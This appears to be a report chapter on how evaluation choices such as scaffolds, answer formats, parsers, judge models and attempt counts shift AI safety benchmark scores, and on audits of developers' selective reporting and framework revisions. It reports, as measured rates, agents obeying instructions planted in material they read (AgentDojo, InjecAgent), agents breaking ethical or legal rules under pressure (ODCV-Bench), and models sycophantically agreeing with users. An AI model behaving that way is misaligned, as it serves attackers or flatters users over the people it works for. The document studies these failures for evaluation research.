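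The budget matters most when a developer compares models. With true differences of 3 points, the best of a hundred prompts is on average 2.9 points above the best of ten. A developer that attacked its old model with a hundred prompts and its new model with ten would report an improvement of about 3 points even if the models were identical. Using the same number of attempts on each model removes this artifact, although attackers who spent months learning the old model's weaknesses may still be less skilled against the new one.

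A failed search is still hard to interpret, because any search finds at best a lower bound on the true maximum, and a registered budget of 200 hours does not guarantee that the testers were skilled or tried hard. A team can check this by including a control, such as a version of the model with a known weakness that the testers have not been told about. If they miss the planted weakness within the budget, their failure to find anything in the real model is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

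If testers think of a better attack after the budget has run out, they should still try it. A stronger attack can only raise the lower bound, so the team can publish the registered result and then the later one, with the extra effort stated. A rule that allows unplanned work only when it could reveal more danger produces false alarms and makes a heavily tested model look worse than a lightly tested one, but these problems are usually easier to accept than a missed danger. The fresh items, however, can be used only once. After the team has seen the scores on them and adjusted its attacks or its model in response, the items are part of the search, and the next release needs new ones.

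## Experiments on how far evaluation choices move a safety score

The worked examples above assumed that the true rates under ten defensible specifications have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Researchers can check such an assumption by rerunning an evaluation on the same model with one choice changed.

Government testers ran into the problem in late 2024, while trying to work together. The AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three scientific benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the measurement network was then called, described the exercise as a trial of methods rather than a search for safety findings. One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A 2026 forum post by the physician David Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*,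 recounts what happened. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet each got a different score. They debugged the test together and traced the difference to output parsing and token limits. (A token limit caps the length of a reply. If it cuts the model off before the last line, the parser has no final answer to find.)

Conditions for agreement were close to ideal, because a math problem has one right answer and no institute had a reason to want a high or low score. The network still concluded that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, repeated that finding when the network moved on to testing AI agents, and the testers again focused mainly on method.

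### The same questions through four kinds of software

The institutes' disagreement prompted Gringras to run a much larger experiment, this time on safety benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in its version of October 1, 2026, covers six models as they stood in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. They answered questions from four benchmarks:

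- BBQ measures social bias with short passages about people from different groups. Some passages state the answer to the question, and others leave it open, so that the right reply is that one cannot tell.
- TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- A mix of XSTest and OR-Bench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones that sound harmful.
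- A set of opinion questions measures sycophancy, here meaning that the model agrees with a view because the user holds it.

Each model received the questions in four ways. In the direct condition, it answered each question in a single call. The ReAct scaffold let it reason and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search before answering. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the first answer for bias, falsehood and similar faults, and the first copy could then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model broke the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

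Averaged over all four benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in the direct condition, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The safe rate fell 7.3 points with map-reduce (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The drops with ReAct and the critic were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered as too small to matter.

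Scores changed more on individual benchmarks than these averages show. The next table gives the change in points from the direct condition, counting only questions that a model answered in both conditions.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

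Only four of the twelve changes meet the 2-point equivalence standard, although the ReAct and critic averages both do. The critic looks harmless on average because its losses on BBQ offset its gains elsewhere. ReAct's small effects are less reassuring than they seem because most of its "scaffolded" answers came from a single call with a longer prompt. The scaffold called the model a second time only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs.

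The conclusion drawn from BBQ can depend on which subset is reported. With the critic, accuracy on the open passages rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, while accuracy on the passages that state the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A developer could report only the open passages and truthfully say that the critic had made its models less biased, while leaving out the large drop in reading comprehension.

### Why map-reduce lowers the score

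Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. When the models split a question into sub-questions, they usually left out the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras traced, half of the original questions contained visible option markers, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions did. The final call still received the full question with its options, but it worked from answers to sub-questions that mostly lacked them.

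To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question for 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items.

| Model | Safe answers of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
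| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore seem to explain much of the loss for four models and none of it for the fifth. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the options, because the restored version also included an instruction to take them into account, and Gringras ran it separately from the main experiment. Longer reasoning did not cause the loss. Asking five models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same items.

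The 7.3-point difference is real for anyone who runs these tests through this scaffold. But we can infer little from it about a product that uses map-reduce to answer open questions, which have no answer options for the scaffold to drop. A developer who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that the scaffold had weakened the model's safety training.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

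On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by less than half a point, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

| Model | Answers that resist the user's view, direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
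| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Opus leads Llama 4 by 38 points in the direct condition and by 2.4 points under map-reduce. If each developer reported its own model's best condition, the lead would be about 20 points. All three comparisons use the same questions and scoring rule.

Gringras looked for the cause after seeing the results. Some sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus kept these details in the sub-questions for half of its questions, and it resisted the user's view in 18.7% of those, compared with 46.0% of the questions where it dropped the details. Llama 4 kept them for a quarter of its questions and showed a similar contrast. This fits the idea that map-reduce helps a model when it hides the user's opinion and hurts a model that keeps repeating that opinion in the sub-questions.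 But the questions where the details were kept may have been harder to begin with, so the pattern doesn't establish the cause.

Gemini has no row because Gringras excluded its sycophancy answers. All 2,000 had come from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator who didn't check which model had served the requests would have published the answers under the wrong name.

### Answer format

Because of the lost options, Gringras ran a further experiment to test how much the multiple-choice format itself affects a safety score. Five of the models answered 220 items in two versions, one with options and one that asked for a free answer. For comparison, the items included two tests that do not measure safety: a general knowledge exam called MMLU and some factual questions about AI.

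| Test | Number of items | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety tests, then, the same models looked between 5 and 20 points safer when they answered freely. The format also changed their order. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus. In free answers Opus led with 75.0% to 60.0%. On BBQ, the distance between the best and the worst model shrank from 6.7 points to 2.5. (The forum post had given 83.0% for BBQ in multiple choice, and thus a difference of 16.2 points. The October figures replace these.)

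The format change may not explain all of the differences, because the scoring method changed too. A program extracted the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the free answers with separate instructions for each test. The models may really be less sycophantic when they don't see the flattering option, or the judge may count vague answers as independent ones, or both.

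Gringras's checks narrow this down only a little. Claude Opus 4.6 reread 30 free answers to BBQ questions and found no grade that was too lenient, but BBQ is where the difference was smallest. The questions about AI show almost no difference, which would count against a generally lenient judge, but there are only ten of them and the 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. The most helpful check, which Gringras names, would be for people to regrade the free answers without knowing where they came from.

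Uncertainty about the cause matters less for selective reporting. A developer has to choose a format and a scoring method together, and both of these combinations are in common use. Choosing one over the other changes the score by 19.6 points on this set of questions, whatever the cause.

### Parsers, keyword lists and judges

Changing the scoring rule can change a result even when the model's answers stay the same. Llama 4 tends to write out its reasoning and mention several options before it chooses one. When the parser took the last option named in the reply instead of an earlier one, the model's BBQ score in one condition rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. Taking the earlier option was clearly wrong, but a team would have to read the replies to notice.

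Gringras made a similar mistake in a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks. The parser looked for a single capital letter, so it picked out the "I" in replies that began "I can determine that". With this error, two frameworks differed by 48 points on the questions about AI, and the gap fell to 15 points after the repair. A second fault left the options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model chose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to make the models strikingly biased. Both results had a plausible explanation, and Gringras found the faults only by comparing raw replies with their scores.

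Evaluators must also decide how to score replies that no parser can read. On the multiple-choice tests, Opus loses 14.7 points under map-reduce if these replies count as unsafe and 10.7 if they are dropped. Dropping them instead of counting them as unsafe turns Gemini's loss of 1.6 points under ReAct into a gain of 0.6. The share of unreadable replies also depended on who hosted the model. For Gemini's multiple-choice answers, it was 3.0% through one provider, where a token limit applied, and 0.6% through two others.

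Evaluators have often used a list of keywords, such as "I cannot", instead of a judge to detect refusals, as did an earlier version of Gringras's paper. On 11,622 replies, the keyword rule and the judge agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. (Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) A model in a scaffold often explains at length why it won't help, and the keyword rule misclassified these explanations as partial compliance.

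Gringras then compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, it showed DeepSeek becoming 14.2 points softer on borderline requests, whereas the judge found a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction. It also flagged harmful information in 39.3% of the sub-calls examined, compared with 4.4% for the judge. The fifth finding held under both methods, with map-reduce reducing needless refusals by 15.3 points under the keyword rule and 13.7 under the judge.

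A judge model works better here, but the choice of judge is another fork. Opus regraded a sample of the refusal answers and agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 94.7% of 3,451 labels. That agreement is high, but the remaining disagreements could still shift the result by up to 5.3 points if they all run in the same direction, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they do. GPT-5.2 regraded a smaller sample from all four benchmarks. Its kappa was above 0.9 on BBQ and TruthfulQA, where the judge mostly has to recognize a chosen option, but 0.49 on the refusal questions, where it has to decide what counts as a refusal.

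### Wording

The critic's effect on BBQ suggested that a scaffold's instructions might matter more than its structure. To separate the two, Gringras used the same four calls in every chain and varied only how forcefully the instructions to check for bias or misconceptions were worded. Six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions under each wording.

The most forceful request to check for bias lowered every model's BBQ score, by 2.3 points for Opus and by 22.0 for Mistral. The models became too cautious. When a passage stated the answer, they replied in 31.6% of cases that it could not be determined, up from 9.4% without the request. The most forceful request to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by between 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama 4. Mild wordings had smaller effects, but even the mildest raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 10.3 points.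 Gringras reports these results without significance tests. The forceful prompts are also an extreme change in wording, since they name the fault that the benchmark measures.

Vaccaro's simulation varied more choices at once, but it tested anchoring, the effect of a previously mentioned number on an estimate, rather than safety. Its 2,430 specifications combine nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a plausible answer, three ways of mentioning the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. Vaccaro measured anchoring with an index that is 0 when the number has no effect and typically between 0.3 and 0.6 for people. Across the specifications, the index ranged from below 0 to above 1.

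That range overstates how far an evaluator could move the result for a single model. It covers 45 pairs of models and questions, and it would be unsurprising if the nine models differed or if answers to some of the five questions were easier to sway. Each pair has 54 specifications, but changing the distance or how the number is mentioned arguably creates a different experiment rather than another way of running the same one. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and makes no claim about whether models really have this bias. The simulation shows how many defensible designs a few ordinary choices produce.

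### Statistical choices

Analysts face more choices after the answers are scored. Gringras repeated the main comparison under 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable replies. Map-reduce lowered safety significantly in all 18. The critic's effect was significant in 15 and ReAct's in 12, so an analyst could have reported either scaffold as harmful or as having no significant effect. The first version of this analysis treated every answer as independent, although the same questions recur across models and scaffolds. Accounting for this repetition changed 13 of the 54 results from not significant to significant.

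Whether a small effect appeared depended on the analyst's choices, while large effects appeared regardless. Safety claims often concern small effects, such as an improvement of a point or two over the previous model.

### Benchmarks that rank models differently

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. In Gringras's data, the benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, and the scaffold for 0.5%. The benchmark's share is large partly because the tests differ in difficulty. In the direct condition, 90.8% of BBQ answers were safe, compared with 33.8% of answers to the sycophancy questions. The scaffold's share is small because it averages over two nearly neutral scaffolds and over models whose scores moved in opposite directions, but DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score still varied by 47.5 points between scaffolds.

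The model accounts for 1.5% of the variance, and the interaction between model and benchmark accounts for 1.9%. How safe a model looks relative to the others therefore depends at least as much on the benchmark as on any general difference between the models.

Composite scores average several tests into a single safety rating. Gringras estimated how well a ranking of models by such a score would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. With only five models and four benchmarks, the data can't show whether the rating is useless or very good. The estimate also depends on which tests are included, and dropping the sycophancy questions raises it to 0.58. Gringras concludes that no one should base a release decision on such a composite. That is sensible given how little evidence there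 is, though the study doesn't prove that composites fail.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement among tests of agents. The paper compared twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out a harmful task for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical or legal rules under pressure to reach a target. The table shows unsafe results for five of the models.

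| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe of the twelve models on two of these tests and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They got 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so these tests agreed no better than chance.

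Most of this disagreement need not be a contradiction, because helping a malicious user, falling for a planted instruction and cutting corners under pressure are different failures. A model may well be prone to one and resistant to another. InjecAgent also does little to rank the models, because ten of the twelve scored exactly zero on it.

The conflict between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain, since both test resistance to planted instructions. Three models followed the planted instructions in every AgentDojo attack and in none of the InjecAgent attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but those agents should then have failed on InjecAgent too. They also point out that the models ranked in much the same order in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. A scoring fault that affected every workplace would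 produce the same consistency, so only the transcripts could rule one out.

Li and colleagues disclose a fork in their own comparison. InjecAgent comes with a basic and a stronger form of attack, and they used the stronger one because most models scored close to zero on the basic one, which made it useless for ranking. That is a good reason, but it means their choice of specification depended on the results.

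Even tests that report a measure with the same name may not be comparable. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogs 195 safety benchmarks and finds that the same metric name often refers to different calculations. Under "attack success rate" and closely related names, some benchmarks count every successful attack, some count each strategy only once, some grade the severity of the result, and some measure how much a defense reduces the damage. A "safety score" can mean that a model leaked nothing, or it can be a weighted average over medical topics. Solanke collected examples but did not count how often this happens.

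Two attack success rates can also be incomparable because they allow different numbers of attempts. If each attempt on a model succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, a team that counts a request as broken when any attempt works will report 2% with one attempt, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred. A developer could compare its own model's one-attempt rate of 2% with the ten-attempt rate of 18% that someone else published for a rival's model.

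### How much room this leaves

These results allow a rough check on the 3-point standard deviation assumed earlier, which implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of four specifications. In Gringras's experiment, the gap between a model's best and worst conditions, averaged across benchmarks, was 6.1 points for Gemini and 13.6 to 27.7 points for the other five models. Much of that gap comes from map-reduce, which few evaluators would choose for a multiple-choice test. Without map-reduce, each of those five models' sycophancy scores varies by 2.2 to 6.8 points across the remaining three conditions, consistent with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The 3-point assumption was therefore reasonable for choices among ordinary setups, but too low when an evaluator also considers unusual scaffolds or another answer format.

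These figures have limits. One person designed the main experiment and built its software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Scores still fall by 5.6 points under map-reduce when Opus is left out. Newer models have since replaced those Gringras tested, and their scores may be more or less stable. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, but not dangerous capabilities, where tasks are longer and elicitation effort varies more.

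None of these experiments shows a developer choosing a specification because it gives a flattering score. The institutes' results differed unintentionally, Vaccaro produced the spread deliberately, and Gringras published the results of every condition. None of them had a product to release or anything to gain from a particular score. Without a developer's run logs, outsiders can look for such choices only by comparing what its system cards report with what they omit.

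## Audits of what developers test, report and leave out

The best-documented case of developers privately testing many versions of a model involves Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which ranks models on general quality. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organizers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into scores. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, which is about 64% for a 100-point lead and about 52% for a 17-point lead.

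### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It also used about 5,800 contests collected between January and March 2025 to identify models being tested privately. In that period, shortly before Llama 4 was released, Meta tested 27 anonymous variants for the main ranking, and Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Arena listed only publicly available models, so a developer could test many variants and leave most of the scores unpublished.

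Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by keeping the best variant, but their two estimates are hard to reconcile. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in the paper's summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Given the expected shifts calculated earlier (1.54 standard deviations for the best of 10 and 1.87 for the best of 20), these estimates imply that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena objected in its reply that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the estimated gain depends directly on the assumed spread.

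The team also submitted its own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary sampling error, since each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. A developer that could keep only the higher score would still have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in quality.

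Arena put the benefit of private testing much lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that fresh votes would eventually remove it. This is plausible if the benefit comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Adding 3,000 new votes to the old ones would halve that bias.

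Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a reasonable defense of choosing among models, provided the developer releases the winning variant. Singh and colleagues complained that Arena did not guarantee this. The defense does not justify choosing among prompts or judge models for a safety test, because customers don't receive the prompt that produced the flattering score.

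The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favored a few large companies, and they found no academic lab with a private model. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Several of the paper's authors, including the first and the last, worked at Cohere when they wrote it. They disclose that the study was prompted by the experience of Cohere, which competes on the ranking. Arena was defending its own product, but it did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

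The researchers could not see the private variants' final scores. They showed that Meta tested many variants and could withhold the results, but not that it published the highest-scoring one. The evidence for selection is therefore indirect, even in this unusually well-documented case.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, developers may still test several anonymous variants, and Arena still sends them the results privately. If a developer later releases one of those models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its method. It has not adopted the researchers' proposal to ban withdrawing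 scores, and its rules don't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried.

### Tests before and after safeguards

Developers can also choose whether to test a model's capabilities before safeguards are added or the finished product's responses to dangerous requests. Either result can look reassuring when the other would not. A model may refuse to discuss chemical weapons even though it has detailed information about them, and one that complies with such requests may be too limited to help.

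*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers had published about these two kinds of test on models from 2024 and early 2025. The paper comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety.

| Developer and model | What FAR.AI found in the developer's reporting |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Tests before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 | Tests before safeguards, on a "low-refusal" version that it did not clearly define |
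| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Tests after safeguards only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A brief statement that it had found no meaningful help to malicious users |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic tests after safeguards |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No safety tests |

FAR.AI then ran both kinds of test on four models. To approximate capability before safeguards, it used multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It also rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference that the multiple-choice scores alone would not have shown.

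These results give a rough check on whether developers left out tests that would have made their models look bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% of the questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests. Both models fell below FAR.AI's illustrative danger thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. Anthropic had left out tests run after safeguards were added, and Google had left out tests run before, but neither omission seems to have hidden a bad result. OpenAI published both kinds of test for o1, which had one of the two highest knowledge scores.

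This evidence is limited, since it covers one branch of chemistry and FAR.AI chose its danger thresholds arbitrarily. Still, the pattern looks more like different reporting habits than like choosing what to report based on the results. Reporting practice has also changed since then. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the finished model refuses harmful requests.

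Each developer's documentation habits also seem to explain much of what the makers of open models disclose. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Almost all had a model card, the usual page describing a model, and 75.2% of the 500 had safety-specific fields. The amount of safety disclosure varied by developer and had almost no relation to a model's popularity. Many cards warned in general terms that the model might produce harmful content, without describing how anyone had tested it.

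A developer that always omits a certain test is very unlikely to be basing that choice on each result. But it may have started omitting the test because it expected unfavorable results.

### Missing settings and in-house tests

When a developer does publish a score, readers often can't reconstruct the specification behind it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. They treated each combination of model, benchmark and metric as one record, and 96.5% of these records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the token limit, which caps the length of a reply, from 95.6%. Token limits were one of the two reasons the three government institutes disagreed over a math benchmark. Records for tests of agents also need to include the testing software,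 the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits, and every agent record lacked the last two.

Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than independent evaluators did. The database held results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the independent reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' reports contained 0.0%. The zero is probably due partly to gaps in the database, since a setting mentioned in a footnote of a system card may never have been entered. The database's field for a link to a preregistered plan is also empty throughout, but some of the evaluations may have had plans that nobody entered.

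Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organizations had reported the same metric, the results differed by more than 5%, a cutoff that makes no allowance for sampling error. Different evaluators therefore often get different results on nominally the same test, as the experiments with scaffolds and parsers suggest they would. Reuel and colleagues count differences in either direction, so these figures don't show whether developers report more favorable scores than outsiders do.

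Only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came solely from developers, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. But these figures cover mainly public benchmarks, which developers may not rely on when they decide whether a product is safe.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in companies or universities. Those in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to assess deployed products. They relied instead on in-house tests, deliberate attacks on the model, user logs and complaints, and constantly changed these methods. One interviewee thought companies often publicized safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, so they could say "oh, my product is okay".

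Five people recruited through professional contacts and social media can't show what is typical, and the interviewers did not ask about selective reporting. The interviews do suggest looking for it in private tests that change continually, which leave a developer far more freedom than a fixed public benchmark and which outsiders cannot rerun. The constant changes may well make them better tests of the product.

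The interviewees also gave ordinary reasons for abandoning a benchmark. Three mentioned saturation, where nearly all models score too well for the test to separate them. One sets an expiration date for each set of test items, assuming that published items soon end up in training data. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. One of them did not know whether anyone used the benchmark and saw little reason to maintain it. A system card that drops an old public test may therefore be dropping one that its makers have neglected for years.

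### Changes in what counts as dangerous

A developer can also change what a score means without changing the test. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that states which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. A company can change the threshold for later results by revising the framework.

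Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of twelve developers' published frameworks. For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn what had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which accepts an account that mentions the commitment or its general class without giving the direction, developers left out 30% of the changes.

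Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings in their accounts of the changes. They missed a larger share of the weakenings in seven of the eight pairs of versions where Zhu compared the two. Developers who wanted to play down unwelcome changes would produce this pattern.

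A less deliberate process could produce it too. A company that adds a commitment usually knows it has something to announce, while a commitment may disappear when someone shortens a paragraph. The coding also deserves some caution, because a Claude model did the first pass, Anthropic's frameworks were among those it coded, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is also the only developer that has routinely published marked-up comparisons showing every edit to its policy, and Zhu counts those five revisions as fully disclosed.

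*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracks revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind made to their frameworks. Between February and August 2025, for example, xAI removed its commitment to external testing of safeguards. A company may weaken a commitment because experience has shown it to be badly designed, and its internal practice may not change at all. Unless the company gives a reason, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change improves the framework or lowers its standards. This matters more when the change comes shortly before a release.

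Zhu could count silent changes because both versions of most frameworks still exist. Zhu leaves out system cards because each describes a single moment. A reader who compares successive cards can notice that a test has disappeared or that its definition has changed, but can't tell what the new model would have scored on the old test. For example, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests, and to find out how much the update changed the score, someone would have to run the old version on Claude Sonnet 5.

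### A published report and its private version

In one recent case, an outside evaluator could compare a developer's public account with the developer's fuller internal one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers, among other risks, the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this danger. According to the summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, more computing power.

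According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, described as more likely too high than too low, but also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

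METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read both versions. It used figures in the private one to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

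Anthropic's public wording accurately described the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. Readers of a report about a threshold of two most need to know whether the true figure might lie on the other side of it. Confidentiality does not obviously explain the omission, because METR later published much the same conclusion. The two texts don't establish whether Anthropic shortened the passage because of what it showed or merely to simplify it.

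Anthropic has not publicly contested the substance of METR's criticism of the August report. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. In a December 4 letter to the chair of a British parliamentary committee, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland wrote that the company broadly agreed with that study's conclusions (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The letter does not discuss the criticism of the August report, but Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator are relevant to it. Cotra quotes an early November filing in which the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November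 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic had changed the threshold in July, before the August report, which lists the update near its beginning. The change alone doesn't count against Anthropic. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had objected that the argument in the company's February report overlooked how far AI could speed up research before automating it completely. The July threshold covers such a speedup, so at least this part of the policy meets METR's objection.

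Readers still have to take METR's word for much of this. In the companion study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. White accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. However, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on weaker terms. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But if a developer can veto reviews, the published ones are a selected sample, so a favorable review is weaker evidence than it would be if publication had been certain.

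### Why a missing test proves little

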